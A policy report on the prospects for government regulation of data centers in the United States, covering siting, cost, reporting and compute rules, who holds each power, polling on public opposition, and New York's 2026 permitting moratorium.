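# Government regulation of data centers: how likely it is, when it may come, and how advocates can prepare for it

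## What counts as regulating a data center, and who has the power to do it?

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers and the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Companies have used data centers for decades to store bank records and photographs, stream films and host websites. They are now building many more, and much larger ones, to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A government can regulate the building (the land it occupies, the power and water it uses, and what its operator pays for them) or the computing done inside it.

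The industry gives the size of a data center in megawatts (MW), which measure how fast the site can draw electricity at a given moment, not how much it uses over a year. Wiseman (2026), in an introduction for Penn State's Center for Energy Law and Policy, estimates that one megawatt from a power plant that runs all the time can supply roughly 400 to 600 homes. Meta has designed its Hyperion campus in Louisiana for up to 5 gigawatts (GW), or 5,000 MW. That is about a fifth of the state's generating capacity and, at Wiseman's upper figure, enough to supply 3 million homes. The stated size is usually a maximum. According to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), operators fill a data center with servers gradually and often start with a larger grid connection than they need.

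American data centers used an estimated 192 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 4.7% of national consumption, according to Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. That is an average draw of about 22 GW. Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt (2026) repeat the estimate in *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a Congressional Research Service guide, but warn that estimates vary, partly because no comprehensive statistics exist.

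A data center for AI differs from one that serves ordinary websites mainly in its chips. Conventional servers use general-purpose processors. AI servers add accelerators, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out huge numbers of similar calculations in parallel and draw far more power in the same space. The IEA expects that by 2027, one rack of AI servers the size of a large refrigerator could have the peak demand of 65 households. The load also changes by more than half of rated capacity within a second, which makes the local grid harder to run. How much the servers run depends on the task. Wiseman's working assumption is that they run about 80% of the time while training a model and about 40% while answering queries. People in the field call the computing capacity used to train or run AI systems "compute" and count it in chips or in operations.

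The two types are hard to separate in practice. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge writes that AI made up about a quarter of data center workloads in 2025. Purser objects to a Senate bill that would define an AI data center partly by its electrical features (more than 20 MW for the site, at least 20 kW per rack), because cloud and business data centers can have the same features. The objection seems right, and a law that regulates AI through the buildings that house it will also affect a lot of other computing.

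Legislatures also disagree about how big a data center must be before a rule applies. President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, the federal permitting law, on December 3, 2026. In the Senate text from that autumn, according to Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), the section on transmission prices had no minimum size. The section protecting other electricity customers had a 20 MW minimum, and several sites under one owner could count together toward it. Broadband Breakfast's *NARUC's Tony Clark Guards State Rate Authority* (2026) reports thresholds of 25 MW in an Ohio utility's terms, 50 MW in one bill before Congress and 100 MW in another. A 30 MW data center would therefore be covered by the Ohio terms but by neither bill.

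### Four kinds of rule

A siting rule determines whether and where a company may build a data center. It can be a zoning ordinance, a condition in a permit, or a moratorium, which is a temporary halt to new permits or construction. In July 2026, New York's governor ordered a moratorium of up to a year on state environmental permits for new hyperscale (very large) data centers.

A cost rule makes a large power user pay for the grid equipment and supply it requires. A utility builds a substation, some lines and perhaps a power plant for a new customer, then recovers the expense over many years through rates that regulators approve. If the customer leaves or uses less power than it promised, the remaining customers may have to pay the rest. Broadband Breakfast reports that Ohio's regulators addressed this risk in July 2025 by approving new terms for the utility AEP Ohio. For up to 12 years,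 new data centers above 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they sign up for, even if they use less.

A reporting rule requires an operator to disclose facts such as electricity use, water use or installed chips. Lawson and colleagues cite a July 2026 Pennsylvania act as an example of a law that requires reporting of energy use.

A compute rule governs who may use AI chips, for what purposes, or what they must disclose, wherever the data center is. The best-known example is US export controls, which require a license to sell the most advanced AI chips to certain countries.

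Siting rules and compute rules can cover entirely different things. A county moratorium can stop a hospital's record store as well as an AI developer, and an export license does nothing about the noise of cooling equipment. Some measures combine both kinds of rule. The Senate bill that Purser criticizes, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders, would halt construction until Congress passes laws on a long list of subjects, including government review of AI products before release. The halt is a siting rule, whatever its sponsor's concerns about AI. The bill would also restrict exports of computing equipment to countries without comparable AI laws, which is a compute rule. A reporting requirement can be either kind, depending on whether the government asks for energy use or a count of chips.

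### Who decides in the United States

In the United States, several authorities share the power to approve a data center. Suppose a company wants to build a 200 MW campus on farmland. It asks the county to rezone the land and a state agency to issue an air permit for its backup diesel generators. It arranges service with the local utility on terms that the state's utility commission oversees. If the new demand would strain the high-voltage network, the grid operator has to study the connection before the site can draw power. A refusal at any of these steps can stop or shrink the project, even if every other authority supports it.

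Towns and counties have zoning power, which they get from the state. Wiseman explains that, depending on what their state allows, they may regulate any aspect of a data center that affects health, safety and welfare, including its looks. Local governments generally have wide authority over land use in "home rule" states. They have less in "Dillon's Rule" states, where they may do only what the state has authorized. A state can also take the power back, as West Virginia has done for data centers that it certifies as "high impact". Lawyers call this preemption, which means that the law of a higher level of government displaces that of a lower one.

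States hold more of the relevant powers than anyone else. Their utility commissions approve the retail rates that data centers and households pay. States also decide where new power lines run and, mostly, where new power plants are built, and many issue air and water permits under authority that federal agencies have delegated to them. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026) counts 38 states that offer data centers some form of tax incentive. A state that wants fewer data centers could start by ending these incentives, which wouldn't require a new regulator.

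The federal government regulates the building mostly through its authority over electricity. Under the Federal Power Act, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate wholesale power sales, interstate transmission and reliability standards, while states regulate retail sales and local distribution, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Most of Texas is outside FERC's authority because its grid does not exchange power with its neighbors. Large data centers complicate the division between federal and state authority because a site that draws as much power as a city may need to connect to the high-voltage network FERC oversees and still be a retail customer. In June 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or revise their rules for large users but left retail service, siting and retail rates to the states, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer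 FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). State regulators remain wary, and their national association had told a House panel in May that a federal takeover of some large users' grid connections would be unprecedented.

The federal government has other powers too. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, notes that infrastructure on federal land is generally exempt from local zoning and argues for strict conditions there. The Commerce Department administers the export controls on chips. Congress can also pass statutes, though the limits of that power are not fully settled. A September 2026 Congressional Research Service report, which Legis1 summarizes, identifies three constitutional powers Congress could use: regulating interstate commerce, taxing, and attaching conditions to federal money. The commerce power looks promising because lower courts have widely treated the internet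 as part of interstate commerce, but no court has ruled on data centers themselves.

Congress may not order state legislators or officials to carry out its policies, a principle lawyers call anti-commandeering. It can require states to consider a policy, pay them to adopt it, or regulate companies directly. If it regulates companies directly, it can also decide how much state law to preempt. A broad preemption clause would override state and local limits on construction. The Clean Air Act instead sets a federal minimum that states may exceed. A federal law on data centers could therefore leave them with more rules or fewer, depending on how much state law it preempts.

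The European Union divides these powers differently. National and local authorities still largely control land use, and EU treaties require every member state to agree to environmental measures that affect town planning. The EU has more power over disclosure and efficiency. Its Energy Efficiency Directive already requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report on their performance. Member governments must write a directive into national law, so an EU rule often has to pass one more stage than an American one. In a centralized state, a single government may hold all these powers. Singapore, a city-state without separately elected town governments, paused new data center development nationwide between 2019 and 2022. Overruling counties in the United States would be harder.

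### From a bill to a duty

Whether data centers will be regulated has no single answer, partly because many bodies can act and partly because people use "regulated" for very different stages of lawmaking. Earthjustice's *Policymakers are Playing Catch-Up with the AI Data Centers Race* counts more than 30 federal bills related to AI data centers, which shows considerable interest, but a bill binds nobody until it becomes law. A bill can also fail after one chamber passes it. In September 2026 the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill directing states to consider making the largest power users pay their full costs, and Senate Democrats then blocked it. In Maine the legislature passed a moratorium bill, but the governor vetoed it.

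Even after a bill is signed, an agency may still have to write the rules that carry it out. CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* describes the December law as requiring data centers to pay for new generation and transmission. But according to PJ Media's *Trump Signed the Permitting Law* (2026), the law gives FERC 90 days to propose a rule on transmission prices and up to another year to finish it. On that timetable, the final rule could arrive as late as March 2028. After a rule takes effect, an agency or a court still has to enforce it against those who ignore it.

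Voluntary promises are not part of this sequence. By August 2026, more than 300 organizations had joined the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which technology companies promise to cover the full cost of their power. Lawson and colleagues note that the pledge has no enforcement mechanism. A utility commission can make the same promise a condition of service, so that a company that breaks it owes money.

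The four kinds of rule stood at different stages in December 2026:

| Kind of rule | Who usually decides in the US | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Siting | Towns and counties, within limits that states set | In force in New York State and in many municipalities; a nationwide halt exists only in bills |
| Cost | State utility commissions for retail rates, FERC for wholesale power and transmission | In force for AEP Ohio's new customers; signed at the federal level, with FERC's rule still to come |
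| Reporting | States and Congress | Enacted in Pennsylvania |
| Compute | Federal government | In force for chip exports |

In the rest of this report, "regulation" means a binding legal duty that is already in force. It must require someone, whether a developer, a utility or a public agency, to do something or refrain from it, and the law must attach a consequence to failure. The duty must also come from a rule aimed at data centers, at power users of their size or at AI chips. If generally applicable air permit requirements and zoning codes counted, whether data centers are regulated would be a trivial question, because those rules already bind them along with everyone else. A law that directs a utility commission to consider a cost rule does not count until the commission adopts one.

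The test does not require proof of enforcement, because many of these duties are too new for anyone to have broken them. This is a weakness for some kinds of rule, such as reporting duties, which may change nothing if no agency checks the reports. A moratorium, by contrast, works on the day an agency stops issuing permits.

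## Why did data centers become a political issue, and is AI the reason?

In March 2025, 65% of American voters supported building more data centers across the country and 14% opposed it, according to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026). By December the two sides were nearly level, and in April 2026 about 36% were in favor and 53% against. Support also fell in Virginia, which has hundreds of data centers. In 2023, 69% of Virginia voters said they would be comfortable with a new one in their community, but only 35% said so when The Washington Post and the Schar School repeated the question, according to *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers* by Halper, Clement and colleagues.

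Opponents blame data centers for higher electricity bills, water use, noise, lost farmland and tax breaks that officials negotiate in private. Some of them also fear AI itself. How long the pressure lasts will depend partly on the mix of these concerns, because a legislature can deal with electricity bills without doing anything about AI.

### What the polls measured

Most polls on data centers measure whether people would accept one near them. Gallup first asked about this on March 2–18, 2026, when 71% of respondents opposed building a data center "in your area to support artificial intelligence, or AI ..." including 48% who were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. Opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking about them in 2001.

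Other polls found much less opposition at about the same time. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that in February and March, 49% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area. The difference from Gallup's result is probably due to the answer choices. Gallup offered four, from strongly favor to strongly oppose, and nearly everyone picked a side. Annenberg also let respondents say that they neither supported nor opposed the idea, and a quarter of them did when it asked again in the summer. The lowest figure comes from a June poll by Milltown, in which 34% said they would oppose a data center near their home and 38% said they would support one, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026).

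Comparing each pollster's results only with its own earlier ones is safer, and it shows that opposition has clearly risen, though the exact level is uncertain. Annenberg's figure rose from 49% to 61% in four months. In polls for the news site Heatmap, local opposition rose from 42% in September 2025 to 51% in February and 71% in May, according to NewsGhana's *Seven In Ten Americans Now Oppose Nearby Data Centers*. By mid-August it had reached 75%, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026).

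Most of the summer and autumn polls, though not Milltown's, found that a majority opposed local construction. Reuters (2026) reported 57% opposition in June, and Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* gives the same figure for late November. Fewer pollsters ask about construction nationwide, but opposition extends beyond local projects. In October, about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centers anywhere in the United States, and an even larger share opposed them in their own communities, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

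The midterm elections of November 3 tested whether any of this affected votes. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 76% of voters in NBC News' exit poll said they would oppose a new data center in their community. For 56%, data centers were a "crucial" (23%) or "major" (33%) factor in their congressional vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that more than half of voters called data centers a major factor, but the issue ranked below the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy. People often call an issue important when a pollster asks about it directly, so the 56% is better evidence that voters cared about data centers than that data centers decided their votes.

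| Pollster | When in 2026 | Respondents | Opposed to one locally | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2–18 | US adults | 71% | Jones |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Six days to June 8 | 4,531 people | 57% | Reuters |
| Annenberg | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | 61% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Embold Research for Heatmap | Mid-August | 2,045 registered voters | 75% | TechRadar |
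| NBC News exit poll | November election | Midterm voters | 76% | Nazzaro and Frazin |
| Rasmussen Reports | Published November 23 | Voters | 57% | Rasmussen Reports |

Opponents have also stopped or slowed a lot of construction. At least 75 projects worth roughly $130 billion stalled or failed in the first three months of 2026, according to Teirstein and Yoder in *America's data center backlash is bipartisan*. Data Center Watch, a tracking project run by the AI firm 10a Labs, attributes at least $156 billion in cancellations to organized local opposition, according to Mother Jones' *Turns out, nobody wants a data center in their backyard* (2026). These totals may overstate the losses, because they count the value of whole projects, and a stalled project may still go ahead later or move to another county. But some of the losses are real. In Virginia, Prince William County gave up its legal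 defense of the zoning for a 1,700-acre campus that could have held 37 data centers.

### Complaints about the building

Pew Research Center has the best figures on which complaints are growing. It asked people whether data centers are "mostly good or bad" for each of five things, first in January 2026 with 8,512 adults and again between July 20 and August 9 with 10,548. The January results appeared in March as Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026) compares the two surveys:

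| Share of all adults who call data centers mostly bad for | January | August | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% | +15 |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% | +12 |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% | +19 |
| Local jobs | 15% | 24% | +9 |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% | +9 |

Part of this rise comes from people hearing about data centers for the first time. *American Trends Panel Wave 185* (Pew Research Center, 2026), which lists the January questions, shows that Pew asked this one only of people who had heard at least a little about data centers. That group grew from 75% of adults in January to 88% in August. Within it, 53% called data centers bad for the environment in January. Dividing the August figure for all adults by 88% gives about 61%, a rise of 8 points, which is roughly half the rise among all adults. On quality of life, the same calculation gives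 40% in January and about 56% in August, so most of that change came from opinions worsening rather than from more people hearing about data centers.

**Electricity bills.** In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 77% of people worried that AI would make electricity more expensive, with similar shares among Republicans, Democrats and independents. That is an expectation, and a data center can either raise or lower household bills. For example, a utility with fixed costs of $1 billion a year that sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours would need to charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover those costs. Suppose a data center then buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours at the same rate. If the utility needs no new equipment, the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour falls to 8.3 cents for every customer. If it has to spend another $300 million a year on lines and power plants and spreads the expense across all its customers,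 the figure rises to 10.8 cents. A power shortage can also raise the wholesale price, even if the utility builds nothing. The Ohio terms for large data centers are meant to make the data centers pay such added costs instead of other customers.

A higher bill after a data center opens is therefore weak evidence that the data center caused it. One respondent to an August survey said that local water and electricity prices had more than doubled since a data center arrived. But energy prices were rising for other reasons in 2026. Dana Fisher of American University told Teirstein and Yoder that the war with Iran had pushed up prices and made people more alert to anything that might add to them. To isolate the data center's share, a researcher would have to compare similar utilities with and without new data centers and allow for fuel costs and ordinary grid repairs. The polls only measure what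 voters blame, which may be enough to produce a law but doesn't show that the law will lower anyone's bill.

Worry about electricity is also a weak predictor of who opposes a local data center. Jones reports that 73% of people who worry about the availability and cost of energy oppose one, compared with 65% of those who don't. The gap is much wider for worry about the environment, at 78% and 52%. When Gallup asked opponents in April for their reasons in their own words, 15% mentioned higher utility bills, according to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*. One explanation is that almost everyone worries about bills, including people who would accept a data center. Electricity would then still be an excellent subject for campaign ads.

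**Water and pollution.** In Gallup's poll, 18% of data center opponents mentioned water, the same share as mentioned energy use, and 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. In September, PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported that Americans had become more concerned about AI's effect on the environment over the past year.

Some of the alarm about water rests on poor evidence. Andy Masley, a blogger who has spent more than a year checking claims about data centers, criticizes a widely read headline that linked a data center's water use to homes where the taps had run dry. The article was about the data center's construction, not the water it used in operation. A second part of the article described a drought in Arizona, where companies were also building data centers, but gave no figures connecting the two. Masley's criticism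 is convincing, but it doesn't show that water is never a problem. Whether it is a problem depends on the site, its cooling system and how much water the area can spare.

Local conditions lead people in very different places to raise concerns about water. In Box Elder County, Utah, where Trump won nearly 80% of the vote in 2024, residents objected to a 40,000-acre project beside the shrinking Great Salt Lake. Its backer, the investor Kevin O'Leary, first refused to make it smaller, but within days he agreed to cut it roughly in half and return excess water to the lake, according to NewsGhana.

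Complaints about **noise, land and daily life** may matter most. In November 2025, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans whether they would support a large data center in their area and how they thought it would affect electricity prices, pollution, jobs, economic growth and quality of life. *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, reports an analysis of the answers by Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the survey. People who expected a data center to lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who expected it to raise them. That link weakened by about half once he accounted for their other beliefs, and the expected effect on quality of life was then nearly three times as important as any other factor.

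The result fits Pew's, where quality of life worsened more than anything else. But "quality of life" can cover noise, traffic, pollution, the view from a window or simply a dislike of the project, and someone who already opposes a data center for another reason will probably say that it would make life worse. The survey also came before most of the swing in opinion. At the time, Americans judged data centers much as they judged other industrial facilities nearby. Respondents gave data centers an average score of 0.51 on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), below a car factory (0.57) and an online retailer's warehouse (0.61) but well above a petrochemical plant (0.37).

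In the Milltown poll that Axios reports, only 8% of opponents said they knew of a data center near their home. Most of the others must be reacting to news, campaigns or a proposed project. This makes opposition harder for a developer to remove, because quieter fans at an existing site won't win over people who have never heard them.

In 2023, 61% of Virginia voters favored tax breaks for data centers that create at least 1,000 jobs, but only 37% did when the pollsters asked again. On a separate question, 67% wanted to end the state's sales-tax exemption, Halper and colleagues report. Americans nationally have also become less positive about what data centers do for local jobs and tax revenue. In January, they were more likely to call data centers good than bad for local jobs (25% to 15%) and local tax revenue (23% to 12%). By August, about as many said bad as good on both questions.

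There is less polling on secrecy, but legislators evidently hear about it. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that several recent bills would ban or limit non-disclosure agreements between developers and public officials, which earlier bills seldom addressed. Under such an agreement, a county may be unable to tell residents which company wants to build. This secrecy can shift a dispute from the site itself to whether the council is honest.

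### Do data centers stand in for AI?

On one view, complaints about water and noise are a more acceptable way to express broader concerns about AI and the companies building it. Most people cannot vote on whether OpenAI trains its next model, but they can attend a zoning hearing. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers represent voters' fear of losing their jobs and livelihoods to AI, along with rising energy prices and anger at powerful technology companies.

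In the October ABC News poll, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society, and 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. CBS News' exit poll found that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good opposed a local data center, while those who expect it to help society were more open to one. Opposition in the Annenberg survey was highest among adults under 30, at 70%, and the same age group was the most likely in the ABC News poll to call AI bad for society. But young adults are also the most likely to call data centers bad for the environment, so their opposition could stem from either concern.

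Masley disagrees, arguing that most opponents mean what they say about environmental and economic harm. He holds this view even though he worries about catastrophic risks from advanced AI himself and might be expected to welcome a popular revolt against it. His main evidence is a Heatmap poll that let people write as much as they wanted about why they opposed data centers. Very few wrote anything like the concerns of AI safety researchers, such as losing control of AI systems.

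Another open-ended survey largely supports Masley. In August 2026, researchers asked 1,000 adults about data centers, and 65% opposed having one in their community. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports the reasons respondents gave: 28% mentioned environmental harm, 15% quality of life, 13% distrust of AI and its industry, and 10% utility costs. The buildings' effects were clearly the main concern, but distrust of AI came up slightly more often than utility costs, which get far more attention from politicians. Masley is right that few people share AI safety researchers' particular worries, but that doesn't make AI irrelevant to the public.

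People may not know their own motives, or may give the reason that sounds most reasonable. Change Research tried to get around this in April 2026 by asking about data centers in two ways. One version described them as powering technologies such as AI, and the other said that they store information and process data, without mentioning AI. Support for building them nationally was 35% in the first version and 37% in the second, while opposition was 55% and 51%. If fear of AI were the main reason for opposition, one would expect a larger difference. The test is limited, however, because by April 2026 many people would have thought of AI as soon as they read "data center" in either version.

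Annenberg's surveys provide the strongest evidence because they tracked attitudes toward both data centers and AI over the same months. Between the spring and summer of 2026, local opposition to data centers rose by 12 points. The share of people expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, which is not a statistically significant change. Since pessimism about AI did not rise over this period, it is unlikely to have caused the increase in opposition on its own.

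People who use AI often are much less likely than non-users to expect it to harm the country, but almost as likely to oppose local data centers. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to harm the country and 64% opposed local data centers. Among those who used it many times or almost daily, the figures were 29% and 60%.

Overall, the evidence favors Masley's explanation of why opposition grew. People probably already distrusted AI, and were therefore readier to believe the worst about data centers once they heard about them. This would explain why the CBS exit poll found that distrust of AI and opposition to data centers were connected, even though Annenberg found that only opposition to data centers had changed. But Annenberg finished interviewing in July, so fear of AI may have contributed more during the autumn campaign.

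State bills on data centers have mostly addressed the buildings rather than AI. Bernard, who tracks these bills for the Halt the Harm Network, an environmental justice group, reports that opposition to AI as a product motivates some local activists but is "almost entirely absent" from state legislation. In Congress, at least 13 of 43 bills on data centers mention artificial intelligence in their titles. This difference partly reflects voters' views, but perhaps more the powers each level of government has. A state legislator who dislikes chatbots can propose a limit on water permits, which states already issue. Members of Congress don't control local zoning and have more reason to present data centers as a matter of national technology policy.

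### How partisan the opposition is

Majorities of both parties oppose local data centers, though opposition is higher among Democrats. Gallup found 75% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans against a data center in their area. Annenberg found 69% and 54%, and the August survey in The Conversation found 76% and 52%. Teirstein and Yoder report a survey in which 53% of conservative Republicans opposed a local data center, compared with 44% of moderate Republicans.

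Polls differ on whether the partisan gap over data centers is widening. In July, hostility was growing faster among Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers, though popularity is low*. In the Politico poll it cited, 53% of Harris voters opposed data center development within three miles of their home, compared with 33% of Trump voters. But in Pew's surveys, the share of Republicans who call data centers bad for the environment rose from 31% in January to 47% in August, while the share of Democrats rose from 50% to 62%, narrowing the gap from 19 points to 15.

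Politicians are more clearly divided. Trump has consistently supported construction, while many Democrats ran against it in 2026. Some Republicans changed sides during the year, most visibly Governor Greg Abbott of Texas. He had promoted the state as a center of AI development before he announced a halt to new permits. He lost in November to Gina Hinojosa, who called it a halt "in name only". Of the 56% of voters who told NBC that data centers were a major or crucial factor, about two-thirds were Democrats and a third were Republicans, though exit polls have methodological limits (Trish, 2026, *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities*). In the August survey, opponents of data centers preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48% to 25%. The link held after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics, but it doesn't show whether the issue won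 people over to Democrats or Democratic campaigns turned their supporters against data centers.

Fracking, the extraction of gas from rock with high-pressure water, is a precedent for an issue like this becoming partisan. Alex Beauchamp of the advocacy group Food and Water Watch, who worked on New York's campaign against fracking, told Teirstein and Yoder that many Republicans opposed it at first, and that he expected other states to follow when New York banned it in 2014. Fossil fuel lobbyists and Republican officials then recast the campaign as an attack on energy production and working people. Only five states now have a ban. Opposition to data centers could become partisan too, particularly if Republican voters start to see it as a Democratic cause after an election in which Democrats gained so much from it.

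Still, the comparison with fracking isn't exact. Fracking gained local allies because it paid royalties to many rural landowners and supported a large workforce, whereas a data center employs few people once it is running. Republican officials also have their own complaints to campaign on. According to Data Center Watch, they tend to stress tax incentives and strain on the grid, while Democrats talk more about the environment.

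### What could keep the pressure up, and what would weaken it

Pressure for siting rules depends mostly on new proposals near where people live. Quality of life was the strongest predictor of support in Ansolabehere's survey and the fastest-growing complaint in Pew's. A single law would have a hard time settling that complaint because every new site has different neighbors. Most planned data centers will be in rural areas, where the share of people calling them bad for quality of life rose from 28% to 45% between Pew's surveys. As long as companies keep proposing large campuses there, local governments will keep facing angry hearings. If investment in AI fell sharply and the proposals stopped, much of this pressure would probably disappear within a year or two, even if nobody's opinion of data centers improved.

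Electricity is different because voters who live far from any data center also pay the bills. Pressure for cost rules can therefore continue after construction slows, and even where data centers aren't to blame, as long as bills keep rising and voters link the increases to data centers. Effective cost rules would weaken that pressure by giving politicians a credible answer, though households whose bills rise for other reasons may not notice that they were spared a larger increase.

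Jobs and tax revenue could soften some of the opposition. In the November 2025 survey, nearly two-thirds of people still expected a data center to bring long-term jobs. Only one of 41 local measures to restrict data centers failed in 2026, in a small North Dakota town where a project was already under way and local leaders stressed the revenue. But Virginia's experience suggests that developers may not be able to rely on these benefits to keep public support. The state has had more time than almost anywhere to see them, yet its voters went from welcoming data centers to rejecting them in about three years.

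None of these remedies would do much about fear of AI, which comes with a separate demand for the government to regulate AI itself. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68% of Americans, including 58% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI, almost the same as in the spring. Advocates of rules on computing can cite that result whether or not the anger about data centers lasts. But they can't assume that someone who turns up to stop a substation will also support requiring a license to train AI models.

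## What have American states and towns already done?

In the summer of 2025, Bernard reviewed 308 data center bills from the previous few years and found that about 98 of them (32%) would have created or increased incentives for the industry. The share fell to about 11% among the 473 newer bills he reviewed in August 2026. Almost 90% of the newer bills tried to deal with, or at least investigate, the problems that data centers bring.

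Legislators lost interest in incentives somewhat more slowly than those percentages suggest. About 54 of the newer bills still offered them, compared with the earlier 98 over a longer period. The share fell largely because bills to restrict or study data centers multiplied. Many of the incentives now reward companies for limiting the damage, for example by capturing waste heat or supplying the site with new nuclear power.

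By the end of July 2026, legislatures had adopted 47 measures, none of them federal. Sixteen imposed new rules on data centers and nine cut incentives. The sixteen are the clearest cases of regulation, because a company that loses a tax break can still build. Another twelve measures included data collection or a study, which might not require anything of operators. Only two increased incentives, both from April 2025. Bernard doubts that studies, modest rules and smaller tax breaks will slow construction much.

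The newer bills also deal with risks that earlier ones seldom mentioned. Some would require developers to provide money in advance to restore the site if they abandon the project. Others would give towns and counties more zoning power or model ordinances.

Long and Webb (2026) report in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* that lawmakers in 15 states had introduced statewide moratorium bills by mid-July, but only Maine's and New York's had passed the legislature.

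### New York

New York's debate started with a proposal for a much longer halt than the one now in force. In February 2026, state senators Liz Krueger and Kristen Gonzalez introduced a bill to stop new data centers capable of using 20 MW or more. Under the bill (New York State Senate, 2026), no state agency, county or town could issue a permit to site, build or start operating one until 90 days after the Department of Environmental Conservation had issued new regulations. The department could not issue them for at least three years and had no deadline after that, so the halt would have lasted at least three years and three months.

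New York's legislature settled on a one-year moratorium. Advocates had sought three years, and Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie called the one-year term a compromise, according to WAMC's *New York to adopt nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026). Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reports that both chambers passed the bill by more than two to one on June 4, three days after its introduction.

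The New York State Senate's *Responsible data center development act* (2026) keeps the 20 MW threshold but would halt far fewer approvals. Only the environmental department would have to stop issuing permits, so towns could still rezone land and approve building plans. The bill exempts permit renewals and any project already under construction when the law takes effect.

Its timing is odd because the department could start issuing permits again six months before it publishes a required statewide report on the effects of data centers. The department has 18 months to write the report and recommend new rules.

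The halt is also the most temporary part of the bill. Electricity and water utilities would have to put large data centers in a separate class of customers and charge that class the full cost of serving it. The utility commission would also have to work out how much of any increase in energy prices came from large data centers, which will be hard to measure, and make them pay for it.

Under the New York bill, developers would have to hold a public hearing at least three months before getting a permit. They would also have to tell residents in advance how much power and water they expect to use and which tax breaks they have applied for. *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers* (Casper, 2026) lists further requirements on labor standards, renewable electricity and investment in the host community. The bill's lasting effects would come from these cost and reporting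 rules, though most coverage calls it a moratorium.

In May, Governor Kathy Hochul was still saying she did not plan a full moratorium, according to WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026). On July 14 she signed Executive Order 62, a narrower moratorium covering data centers that use or could use 50 MW or more. It exempts those that mainly serve manufacturing, research, education or medical care. The environmental department must set aside applications for discretionary permits, which require officials' judgment and not just a check that the applicant meets fixed requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) stresses that the order does not ban construction. A project of any size can go ahead if it needs only local approvals.

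For other projects, a lot depends on whether the permit application was complete before July 14. Suppose two companies each plan a 200 MW campus and need a state air permit. The first company's application was complete before that date, so the department can keep processing it. The second company's application still lacked a document, so it has to wait. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) explains that the legislature's bill would spare the second company if it had already started building, but the order makes no such exception.

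The order sets no maximum length for New York's data center moratorium. The pause ends when the Department of Public Service, which works for the utility commission, completes a statewide study of data centers' environmental effects, and the order sets no deadline for that study. Many accounts, including Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026), say the pause will last at most one year. The law firm Foley & Lardner traces the figure of about a year to Hochul's description of how long the study will take. If the study runs late, the pause will continue without anyone voting to extend it.

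By May 2026, data centers had asked to connect nearly 12 GW of new demand in New York, and more than 8 GW of that had joined the queue in 2025. The order sets firmer dates for its work on the grid. The Department of Public Service must hold a technical conference on large connections by December 31, 2026, and publish a proposal by February 12, 2027. It must also consider making data centers pay for grid equipment upfront and contribute to an insurance pool. Those ideas could become permanent cost rules, but the order does not itself impose them.

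Courts may also have to decide whether the order is lawful. Davis Wright Tremaine says it is unsettled whether a governor can suspend permit processing on her own authority and whether companies that have already invested heavily have a right to continue.

Hochul's staff defended the order as the fastest way to act while she negotiated a complicated bill with the legislature, according to Foley & Lardner. She also promoted the order heavily in her reelection campaign. She is separately talking with lawmakers about ending the sales-tax exemption and other subsidies for data centers, according to Rockland County Business Journal's *Governor Hochul Signs Executive Order Imposing One Year Moratorium* (2026).

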